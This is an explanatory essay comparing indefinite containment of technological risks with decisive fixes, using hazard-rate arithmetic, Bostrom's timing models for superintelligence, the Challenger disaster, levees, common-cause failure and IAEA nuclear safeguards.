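# Containing a technological risk indefinitely versus seeking a decisive fix

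## Managing a risk forever or trying to end it: the terms and the arithmetic

People deal with a dangerous technology in two broad ways. One is to contain the danger through an effort that never stops, as when inspectors visit nuclear plants, health agencies watch for outbreaks, and software companies repair flaws as researchers or attackers find them. The other is to seek a decisive fix, a measure meant to end the danger so that the effort can stop. Proposals for such fixes go back at least to 1946, when American officials drew up a plan to put atomic energy under international ownership. A current example is the hope that AI will find and repair every flaw in the world's software.

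Suppose builders find an unexploded wartime bomb under a street. The city can fence it off, reroute the traffic and send someone to check on it every month for as long as it lies there. That is containment. Or a disposal team can defuse the bomb and take it away, which is a decisive fix. The team may of course set the bomb off, and the chance that carrying out a fix itself causes a disaster is the fix's one-time risk. Whatever danger remains after a fix has worked (a second bomb that nobody found, say) is the residual risk. For containment the quantity that matters is the hazard rate, the chance per year that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. The hazard rate goes up if the city tires of paying for the fence. Containment decays, in general, when the hazard rate rises because the technology spreads or because effort, money or political agreement falls away. (AI researchers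 also use "containment" for locking a system into a test environment, which is a different matter.)

Most measures fall between indefinite containment and a decisive fix. A vaccine protects a child for years after a dose or two, but next year's children need it as well. A treaty that abolishes a class of weapons still needs people to check that nobody is building them.

### Weinberg's fix and Weinberg's bargain

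Much of the vocabulary comes from the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he asked how far engineers could get round social problems by turning them into technical ones. He reasoned that solving a social problem requires persuading a great many people to behave differently, while a technical project requires far fewer decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy, for example, it was comparatively easy to mobilize the Manhattan Project. A "technological fix" would remove a social problem, or at least make it more tractable, without changing people's attitudes. Weinberg's clearest example was birth control. The pill works only while a woman keeps taking it, so a brief lapse can undo a month of resolve, whereas the intrauterine device requires only one decision. His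 boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought the nearest thing yet to a fix for war because it had set the instinct of self-preservation firmly against large-scale war without making anyone more tolerant.

Weinberg called such fixes "incomplete and metastable", meaning that they hold only until a large enough disturbance, and he granted that they tend to replace one social problem with another. He thought the peace kept by the hydrogen bomb was fragile in the short term because an aggressor still had the advantage, and in the long term because peace could not be permanent until the gap between rich and poor nations closed. He did claim that technology gives society more time to deal with a problem. A technological fix in his sense is therefore different from a decisive fix. It may be partial, and a decisive fix could be a change of institutions rather than a device, as international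 ownership of atomic energy would be.

Weinberg described nuclear power as a Faustian bargain in *Science* in 1972. Society would get an almost inexhaustible supply of energy from breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they burn. In return, it would have to be far more vigilant, and keep its institutions running far longer, than it was used to. Fixing the energy shortage this way would create a risk that society had to contain permanently.

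In *Beyond the Technological Fix* (1978), Weinberg worked out what that duty would involve. A large reactor contains about 15 billion curies of radioactivity, and reactors will contain as much in 500 years' time, so nobody can simply abandon one. His model was the Dutch dike system, which a cadre of professionals has maintained for about 1,000 years. He noticed that very old institutions, such as cathedrals and universities, tend to have fixed, almost hallowed sites, and he proposed confining the whole American nuclear enterprise to about 100 large sites, set aside for it permanently, much as land is for a national park. He admitted that no one could guarantee such permanence, recalling that Hitler had also expected his Reich to last 1,000 years.

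The economist Allen Kneese had already rejected comparisons of this sort in *The Faustian Bargain*, a statement written for the US Atomic Energy Commission, because later generations could have dismantled the Pyramids had they wished, whereas radioactive waste would need isolation for at least 200,000 years even if the reactors ran for only a few decades. He mistakenly wrote that the North Sea's breach of the dikes in the 1950s destroyed property but took no lives. The flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. This correction hurts Weinberg's case more than Kneese's, because it means that even this exemplary institution has had a catastrophe within living memory. Kneese advised staying out of the bargain by phasing out the existing reactors, moving the scientists to fusion, geothermal and solar energy, and keeping fission as a standby in case those failed, an option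 that is open only while a technology is still small.

Weinberg was rather vague about which problems a technology can settle. Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University offered three rules for identifying them in a December 2008 *Nature* article. ASU News summarized the rules in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. First, the technology must itself embody most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. Second, people must be able to assess its results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Third, research does best when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

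Sarewitz and Nelson contrast vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine deals with almost all the variables that matter in preventing a disease, so it works reliably even within what they called "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". People have objected to vaccines from the start, but the results are hard to dispute, and two centuries of improvement have built on a core that came from folk wisdom and trial rather than basic research. Teaching reading has no such core, and no method has won wide or lasting dominance. Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence that the teaching had become more effective even over a century. When a problem fails the rules, ASU News reports, they wanted governments to present research on it as a long exploration with a significant chance of failure, and to stop advertising it as a coming solution.

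The rules are more useful for identifying hopeless fixes than dangerous ones. Weinberg's hydrogen bomb probably fails the rule about agreed criteria, since historians still dispute how much of the peace it explains. But a measure could pass every rule and still carry a serious one-time risk. Whether that risk is worth taking is a matter of arithmetic, and depends on how much danger would remain under containment.

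### How a yearly hazard adds up

Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Over a short stretch of time Δt the chance of disaster is about λΔt, so the chance of getting through is about 1 − λΔt. To survive a long period one must get through every stretch of it, and the chances multiply. As the stretches become shorter the product approaches

S = exp(−H),

where S is the chance of survival and H, the cumulative hazard, is λ summed over the whole period. The economist Li Gan, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a study of rules for slowing AI development, gives a small example. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the chance of catastrophe in that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. It comes out slightly under 12% because the disaster can happen only once.

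With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the cumulative hazard H after a century is 100 × 0.01 = 1, and the chance of survival is exp(−1), about 37%.

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, its sum over all future time, H, is 0.01 × 10/ln 2, or 0.144. That equals the total hazard from 14.4 years at the starting rate, and the chance of surviving for ever is exp(−0.144), about 87%. If the hazard took fifty years to halve instead of ten, H would be 0.72 and that chance would fall to about 49%.

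In the last example, containment decays: the hazard starts at 0.1% a year but doubles every ten years. Over fifty years, H is 0.001 × (10/ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1), or 0.447, and the chance of disaster is about 36%. Had the hazard stayed at 0.1%, the chance would have been about 5%. An observer would have trouble telling the two cases apart early on, because the chance of disaster over the first ten years is 1.4% with the rising hazard and 1% with the constant one.

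The total hazard can rise as the number of installations grows, even if no single one becomes less safe. Weinberg used an estimate that a given reactor has a 5 in 100,000 chance of melting down each year. With 100 reactors, that means one meltdown every 200 years on average, which he thought acceptable. With 10,000 reactors, a number he thought planners had to contemplate, it means one every two years, and he thought the same chance per reactor was then probably too high.

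The table gives the chance of survival for these cases and for one more, a hazard that falls for ever but ever more slowly.

| Hazard rate per year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 61% | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every ten years | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1%, down to a half after 10 years, a third after 20, a quarter after 30, and so on | 84% | 79% | 67% | 0 |
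| 0.1%, constant | 95% | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| 0.1%, doubling every ten years | 64% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the condition behind the final column. For catastrophes that end civilization, the chance of surviving forever is above zero only if H stays finite. H grows without limit under any constant hazard, however small. It also grows without limit in the third row, even though the hazard there falls every year. Indefinite containment therefore has a chance of working only if the hazard falls fast enough to keep H finite, which matters to the philosopher Toby Ord and others who argue about humanity's whole future.

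Containing a risk forever is a demanding standard, and governments seldom plan for it. A constant annual risk of 0.1% leaves about a 90% chance of survival after a century, and something better may turn up in that time. Weinberg's remark about buying time applies to containment at least as well as to gadgets. But the risk continues during the delay, and it has to be weighed against how the delay affects the prospects for a fix.

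### When to take a one-time risk

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the decision to launch AI far more capable than people to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day but, if it goes well, gives the patient many more years of life. The choice has the same structure for any fix.

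His names for the two kinds of danger are now standard in the literature on catastrophic risk. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces them to his book *Superintelligence*. State risk comes from being in a particular condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from moving to a new condition and in general does not depend on how long the move takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as a single spike. Containment leaves a continuing state risk, while a fix carries a one-time step risk. In Gan's model, slowing AI development adds months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged, unless somebody uses those months to make the step safer.

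Let q be the one-time risk of a fix, and suppose for now that a fix that works leaves no residual risk. If the choice is between using the fix today and never using it, the chance of survival is 1 − q with the fix and exp(−H) with containment, where H is the cumulative hazard over the period considered. The fix does better if q is less than 1 − exp(−H). With a constant hazard of 1% a year, q must be below about 10% over ten years, or 63% over a century. Over an unlimited horizon at that hazard, the fix does better for any q below 100%.

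That last result ought to make the reader suspicious. It assumes that the hazard will never fall, and it treats the choice as now or never. In practice people can usually wait and use the time to make the fix safer, so that q becomes a falling function of time, q(t). If they contain the danger until time T and then use the fix, their chance of coming through both is

exp(−H(T)) × (1 − q(T)).

Waiting one more year reduces the total risk by the amount that q falls in that year. It also adds a risk of λ(1 − q), which is the chance that the disaster happens during the year, λ, multiplied by the chance that the fix would have worked, 1 − q. (If the fix was going to fail anyway, the earlier disaster makes no difference.) So waiting is better as long as q falls by more than λ(1 − q) in the year.

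Suppose that q, the chance that the fix ends in disaster, is 20% and falls by one percentage point a year. If the hazard rate is 0.5% a year, waiting a year lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.4 of a point, but the safer fix raises it by a full point, so it is better to wait. If the hazard rate is 2%, the loss is 1.6 points and it is better to act. The break-even rate is 1.25%. If q keeps falling at the same pace, it reaches zero after twenty years. Waiting until then raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 80% to about 90% at the lower hazard rate, but reduces it to 67% at the higher one.

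The best moment to act comes when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, a condition Bostrom credits to a 2021 model by Binder. In Bostrom's own models, both very fast and very slow progress on safety favour acting early. Fast progress soon makes the risk so low that there is little left to wait for, and with slow progress, waiting reduces the risk very little. Rates in between justify the longest delays. The rule is based only on the year ahead, so it can mislead when progress comes in bursts. Bostrom expects safety work on advanced AI to go fastest just after the system exists and researchers can examine it, which would justify a short pause at that point even if the years before it had yielded little. He adds that if tests can reveal how dangerous a fix is, the timing should depend on their results rather than a date set in advance, with early action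 if they go well and delay if they do not.

Residual risk changes all of these calculations. Let r be the annual hazard rate that remains once the fix has worked. Using the fix now gives a chance of survival over N years of (1 − q) × exp(−rN), compared with exp(−λN) for containment at a constant hazard. The fix removes only the difference, λ − r. With a hazard of 1% and a horizon of a century, a perfect fix was worth a one-time risk of up to 63%. That limit drops to 39% if the fix halves the hazard, and to about 9.5% if it removes a tenth of it. The rule for waiting changes in the same way, with λ − r in place of λ. In the earlier case of a 2% hazard, where it was better to act, a residual hazard of 1% cuts the loss from a year's delay from 1.6 points to 0.8, making it better to wait. If the residual hazard never falls, H again grows without limit, so the fix amounts to a better form of containment.

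In Bostrom's simplest model, the acceptable risk of launching superintelligent AI can depend heavily on how long people would live if the launch succeeded. The model counts the expected remaining years of people now alive, which he puts at 40 on average. If a successful launch raised that average to 1,400 years, launching immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below about 97%. If it raised the average only to 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%. The model leaves out people not yet born, and Bostrom leaves the question of how to count them for later work.

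### What the formulas leave out

The formulas cover a single disaster of fixed size. Real fixes often replace many small failures with the possibility of one large failure that harms everyone at once. This is concentrated risk, and it is related to common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Suppose a failed fix would do ten times the harm of a failed containment. To do less harm on average than a century of containment at 1% annual hazard, the fix must then carry a one-time risk below about 6%, compared with 63% if the harms were equal. If the larger failure would be irreversible and the smaller one would not, it is doubtful that any multiplier captures the difference.

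Nobody knows the probabilities of the gravest dangers. Kneese asked how one calculates the actions of a fanatical terrorist, and he worried that the benefits of nuclear power would seem more real than its hazards because economists could count them more easily. Estimates of progress towards a fix can be just as uncertain. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of AI safety research buys, so the speed at which q falls, which the rule for waiting depends on, is a guess in that case. Using an average hazard can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an analyst thinks a hazard of 0.1% a year and one of 1.9% a year are equally likely. The average hazard of 1% would give a 37% chance of surviving a century. The correct figure is the average of the two survival chances, 90% and 15%, or about 53%. Here the shortcut makes containment look worse than it is, but if the hazard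 may be rising, it can just as easily make containment look better than it is.

Kneese's deepest objection was about who bears the risk. He argued that weighing total costs against total benefits makes sense only if it does not much matter who gets which. With nuclear waste, the people who would bear the danger live many generations after those who used the electricity. He concluded that physicists and economists had no standing to make the choice and that Congress should make it openly. A fix raises the same problem among people alive at the same time. Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* notes that the development of a technological fix is "generally concentrated in a few hands", while a great many people live with the consequences. Those people also have different interests. Bostrom reckons that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people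 who are secure and comfortable.

The few people who make the decision may also face a different hazard from everyone else. Suppose the one-time risk of a fix, q, falls by a tenth each year. Under the rule for waiting, people act once q falls to λ/(λ + 0.1), where λ is the annual hazard they face without the fix. A world facing a hazard of 0.1% a year would act when q is about 1%. A government that cares only about its own survival, and puts the chance of its own destruction at 1% a year, would act when q is about 9%, and the rest of the world would share the disaster if the fix failed.

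## Why precautions weaken and why single safeguards fail all at once

Containment can weaken without anyone deciding to give it up, often because the technology gets cheaper. The total hazard then rises with the number in use, as with Weinberg's reactors, even if every new owner is as careful as the first. Jamming satellite navigation was once a job for armed forces. In 2012, a New Jersey driver used a cheap jammer to hide his company truck from his employer and unintentionally disrupted a landing system at Newark airport.

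Precautions also weaken when money runs short. Johan van Veen, an engineer with the Dutch water authority, had warned since the 1930s that many dikes in the south-west were too low. The Second World War and then the rebuilding of the country took priority over raising them, and in 1953 the sea broke through.

Expertise can lapse without anyone noticing. The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795, and scurvy nearly disappeared. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. By then, steam had shortened voyages so much that sailors seldom had time to fall ill, so the mistake stayed hidden until scurvy struck the Arctic expedition of 1875. Some physicians later blamed tainted meat. Kenneth Carpenter tells the story in *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C* (1986).

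Quiet years can make a precaution look like a waste of money. PreventionWeb describes a study of about a million policies that a publicly backed Florida insurer handled between 2002 and 2008, when violent hurricane years were followed by calmer ones. The larger the catastrophic loss, the lower the deductible (the part of a loss that the owner bears) that homeowners chose at renewal. Some of that may be sensible, since owners can learn something about their houses from a storm. But if they buy more cover because the losses are fresh in their minds, they will tend to have the least cover after a long calm.

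### Near misses

In a near miss, only chance prevents a disaster. The best-known series of near misses preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A pair of rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the boosters, and hot gas escaped. NASA had seen gas damage the rings on earlier flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how the agency came to accept this damage.

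Engineers examined the O-ring damage, thought they understood it and tried a remedy, such as a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, so the remedies seemed to work (Columbia Magazine, *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*). Each review compared the latest damage with what the last review had allowed, and even the worst erosion had not made a joint fail. Vaughan describes NASA as continually widening the bounds of acceptable risk (Retro Report, *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*). She called this process the normalization of deviance, and it did not require anyone to gamble knowingly. Vaughan points out in *System Effects* that many parts showed anomalies on every mission, so the O-rings stood out as a warning only in hindsight.

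The safe returns were weak evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the Challenger accident, reported that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had returned safely from all 24 missions before Challenger's last. The chance of such a run was 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the run favours the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. The fleet eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

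The second was Columbia, in 2003, after a briefcase-sized piece of foam from the fuel tank hit its wing. The designers had assumed that nothing would hit the heat shield, but debris had hit it on earlier flights too. An Engineers Ireland article describes how NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. It recommends recording every gap between expected and actual performance, because a measurement is harder to dispute than a judgment about whether a failure was small.

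Experiments reproduce part of this pattern. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA staff rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager with the near miss was rated about the same as the successful one, and only the manager whose mission failed got a significantly different rating. In another experiment, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and that group took more risk. The participants seem to have felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. Their choice could still have been a reasonable response to evidence, since a rover that has survived earlier dangers might be tougher than expected.

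*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that participants whose homes had escaped flood damage by luck bought less insurance than others, and some bought none. Those who had escaped a hurricane by luck were less willing to evacuate. According to Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security*, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters made the same choices as the general public.

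A near miss can make people less careful or more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about a harmless near miss, others about one with salient bad consequences, and the rest about none. Only the harmless near miss reduced precautions, apparently by making people more optimistic. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes near misses seen as a disaster avoided from those seen as a disaster that "almost happened", and the second view can make people more careful.

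Outside the laboratory the evidence is mixed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose work Dillon cites, studied South Carolinians who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran followed. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that after a wildfire narrowly missed a community, residents thought the risk was lower but planned more precautions. Like most of the laboratory studies, it recorded what people intended to do, not what they did. Near misses do not always make people complacent, though normalization of deviance is a real danger for an organization that repeatedly takes the same risk and gets away with it.

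### Precautions that store up danger

A precaution can also make the eventual disaster larger. The geographer Gilbert White raised this problem in his 1942 dissertation, *Human Adjustment to Floods*. The introduction to *Interview with Gilbert F. White* credits him with showing that levees and dams can increase flood damage, because people develop the land these structures supposedly protect. Researchers call this the levee effect.

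If a plain floods once every ten years on average and each flood does $1 million of damage, the average loss is $100,000 a year. A levee that stops everything except the once-in-a-century flood cuts that to $10,000. If owners then build until five times as much property is at risk, the average loss rises to $50,000 a year, still half the original figure, but a flood that gets past the levee does $5 million of damage. The levee raises the average loss only if the property at risk grows more than tenfold.

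Growth on that scale looks unusual. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) estimated that new levees in the United States raised the rate of housing development by more than 50% compared with unprotected areas, though the effect weakened over the following decades. If the number of houses grows by 3% a year instead of 2%, there are about 63% more of them after fifty years. At those rates the levee still prevents most of the average loss, but the rare flood does more harm.

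Levees may raise the death rate in a flood, because people behind them may stop preparing. New levees went up around the village of Char Jabbar in Bangladesh in 1964, and many people moved in. The sea overtopped the levees in the cyclone of 1970, and about 6,000 people died. In *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality*, Ferdous, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2020) looked for the same pattern along the country's Jamuna River, which has had a levee on only one bank since the 1960s. In one pair of districts, the protected one had 1,730 people per square kilometre and was adding 22 a year, while the unprotected one had 1,100 and was adding 10. The record flood of 2017 covered similar shares of the protected and unprotected land, but it killed 3 people per 100,000 in the protected rural area and 1 per 100,000 in the unprotected one. The better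 protected of two towns also had the higher death rate, 2 per 100,000 against 1.

The difference in deaths is weak evidence because these rates imply only about nine deaths altogether among the four areas' roughly 485,000 inhabitants. Two or three more deaths in one place would change the comparison. Ferdous and colleagues themselves advise caution, and they add that the protected areas suffered less from ordinary floods and had grown richer. Counting only rare disasters leaves out these benefits.

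Levees can also raise the water level by confining the river. *Modeling residual flood risk behind levees, Upper Mississippi River, USA* (Pinter, Huthoff and colleagues, 2016) found that one levee system prevented at least $51.1 million of damage a year, mostly to farms. According to UC Davis' *Behind the Levee*, the same system also made flood damage more likely for a third of the homes behind it.

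Governments can counteract the levee effect. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared thousands of American levee systems with about 70 years of land-use records. Towns spread faster on the protected plains than in the surrounding counties, but the effect later reversed, perhaps because of legislation. Miyuki Hino, a planning professor, says in Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) that avoiding such building "is doable". But the rules may shift some building to just outside the official floodplain, which is the land with a 1% chance of flooding each year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that 24% of the country's developed land lies within 250 metres of that boundary, where floods still reach.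 Some of this clustering must predate the rules, since many American towns grew up along rivers.

Firefighting can increase future danger more directly. In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to control every fire by ten o'clock the next morning. They put out many small fires that would have cleared brush and dead wood, so fuel accumulated. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (2024) describes another mechanism that doesn't depend on accumulated fuel. Because crews put out mild fires but fail to stop extreme ones, a growing share of the fires that spread are extreme. In the study's simulations, this "suppression bias" had a larger effect over a human lifespan than either fuel accumulation or climate change alone.

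*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports another simulation, with results more favourable to suppression. Strong active firefighting cut the area burnt in a Mediterranean landscape by up to about 89%, and a changing climate made little difference to that figure. A more opportunistic strategy cut it by only 9 to 11%. The two studies are compatible, because suppression can reduce the area that burns while making the remaining fires more severe. But the 89% reduction depends on crews staying strong, and if their budget were cut after decades of success, a great deal of unburnt land could catch fire.

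### Shared causes and shared systems

Engineers usually guard against the failure of one safeguard by adding others. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But failures are often not independent. A single event can disable several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst over Iowa, and the debris cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, whose lines ran close together. More than a hundred people died in the crash landing.

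The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming proposed in 1975, puts a number on the problem. Let Q be the chance that one safeguard fails, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause which disables all the others as well. The chance that n safeguards fail together is about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

With three safeguards, a Q of 1% and a β of 10%, the first term is 1 in 1,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. Joint failure is therefore about a thousand times more likely than it would be if the safeguards failed independently. With only two safeguards the total would be 1.08 in 1,000, so the third adds almost no protection. Halving β halves the risk, and engineers can do that by buying from different makers or running the lines along different routes. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every safeguard or just one, and β is hard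 to measure because joint failures are rare.

Sharing a whole system carries the same danger. If a hundred towns each have their own power plant, and each plant independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, then on average one town a year loses power. The chance of even six failures in one year is only about 1 in 2,000. If a single plant with the same 1% chance of failing supplied all the towns, the average would still be one town a year, but there would be a 1 in 100 chance each year that all hundred lost power together.

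The shared plant also looks safer. It has a 90% chance of running for ten years without a failure, whereas the chance that all hundred separate plants do so is about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who judges by the record will prefer the shared plant, and it might actually be better on average if the towns could together afford better equipment. Blackouts would then be rarer, but each one would still affect every town.

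Dan Geer and six other security specialists applied this reasoning to software in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Microsoft's operating systems ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, so a worm that exploited one flaw could attack almost all of them, as a blight destroys a field planted with a single crop. They also argued that Microsoft tied its programs tightly together to keep customers, and that the added complexity produced more flaws. Among other remedies, they wanted governments to consider keeping any one operating system below half of the machines in a critical industry. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft over competition law published the paper. That may explain why the paper focused on Microsoft, but it does not weaken the argument.

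Defenders of uniformity replied that identical systems are easier to maintain, because one repair fits every machine and administrators have only one set of settings to learn. Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider developed this case in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many attacks exploit badly configured machines, and uniformity makes configuration mistakes rarer. Against flaws in the program itself, they favoured varying each copy automatically, for instance by rearranging its layout in memory, so that an attack that works on one copy often fails on the next.

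Diversity has a drawback even if repairs are equally easy. Suppose two operating systems each run half the world's computers, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of a devastating worm. With a single system, the chance of losing everything would be 10%. With two, it drops to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. A company that cannot tolerate any intrusion might reasonably choose uniformity, while a government worried about losing every computer at once should want variety. Applying the same repair everywhere can also cause failures everywhere at once, as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world.

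### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked in *Searching for Safety* (1988) how far a society should try to prevent such failures in advance. He distinguished "anticipation", the effort to predict and prevent dangers before they do harm, from "resilience", the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. He thought anticipation made sense where people understood a danger well and could predict it. Elsewhere it would use up money on dangers that might never arrive and leave less for those nobody had foreseen. He preferred small-scale trial and error, backed by general resources such as wealth and knowledge, which help against almost any danger. He argued that forbidding every trial that might go wrong also loses the safety that successful trials would have brought.

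The hundred separate power plants suit Wildavsky's approach. They fail often enough to keep repair crews in practice, and a town that loses power has neighbours that can help. By contrast, levees and fire crews stop the small floods and fires that people might have learned from.

Resilience depends on something surviving that can recover. If the first serious error destroys the whole system, along with the wealth that could have funded a recovery, there is no second trial. People must rely more on anticipation in such cases, even though high stakes don't make a danger easier to predict. It may still be possible to run small trials that cannot spread, and to investigate near misses as thoroughly as accidents.

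## Nuclear inspection, and what bombing Iran's plants did to it

Few people would be in a position to learn from a nuclear war, so governments have mainly tried to anticipate the danger, above all through inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, carries out the inspections. Since 1970 it has worked mostly under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. All other members promise never to build any, and they let IAEA inspectors check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, have no end date. The American planners of 1946 had doubted that inspection alone could ever be enough.

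### Why inspectors count material

Physicists have known in outline how to build a nuclear bomb since 1945, and designs are easy to copy, but the material is much harder to get. Mined uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5% uranium-235, while weapon designers prefer about 90%. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactors and must be chemically separated from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Either route requires a large plant, unusual equipment and, for a country new to the work, years of effort. Inspectors therefore do not need to track everything a country's physicists know if they can track its enriched uranium and plutonium.

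Most of the work of enrichment comes early. If a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 of which are uranium-235, and loses none of the uranium-235, it must remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5%, another 128 to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%. Enriching uranium to 60% therefore takes almost as much effort as enriching it to weapon-grade, even though 60% is only two-thirds of 90%.

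Engineers measure this effort in separative work units. By the standard formula, making enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units. One of Iran's better centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at great speed, does about 5 units a year. A linked set of 170 would need more than six years.

### How safeguards work

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more) and 8 kg for plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Critics have long thought them too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and later designs needed less.

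A government starts by declaring its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors visit each plant to check that it matches the design the government submitted, so that they know where material could leave the building. Under the original rule, a government could wait to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before the plant received nuclear material. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, requires the government to submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

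Each plant then keeps accounts much as a bank does. At intervals the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If the measurements come to 548 kg, inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg. They can usually do this for a small store. But a large reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, may handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so even careful bookkeeping can't show that one bomb's worth isn't missing.

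Seals and cameras help make up for this. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, although it cannot stop them. Cameras record movements between visits. Together they preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge. If a container was full in March and neither the seal nor the recording shows any interference, inspectors don't need to measure it again in April. Once continuity breaks, they must measure everything again.

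During a visit, inspectors count containers, weigh some, measure the radiation from others and send samples to a laboratory. They don't need to open every container. If a government has emptied 10 containers out of 100, inspectors who open 20 at random have about a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one. If it has emptied only one, the chance is 20%, so inspectors take more care with containers that hold a lot.

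How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. Under its "timeliness goals", the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium within about a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. It has no power to stop a diversion. Its board can only report the country to the UN Security Council, so the arrangement depends on detecting a diversion early enough for other governments to act.

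These checks cover only declared material, so a secret plant would not show up in the accounts. To address this, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, and about 140 countries now apply it. These countries must report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, and must admit inspectors to places beyond the declared plants, often at a day's notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect uranium particles, a few of which can show how far the uranium has been enriched. Without the protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states in Iran's case.

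### The record since 1963

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be 15, 20 or 25 by the 1970s. Today there are nine: the five recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Six countries have built their first bomb since Kennedy spoke, about one a decade, and one of them, South Africa, gave its bombs up. North Korea is the only country to have joined the NPT and then built a weapon.

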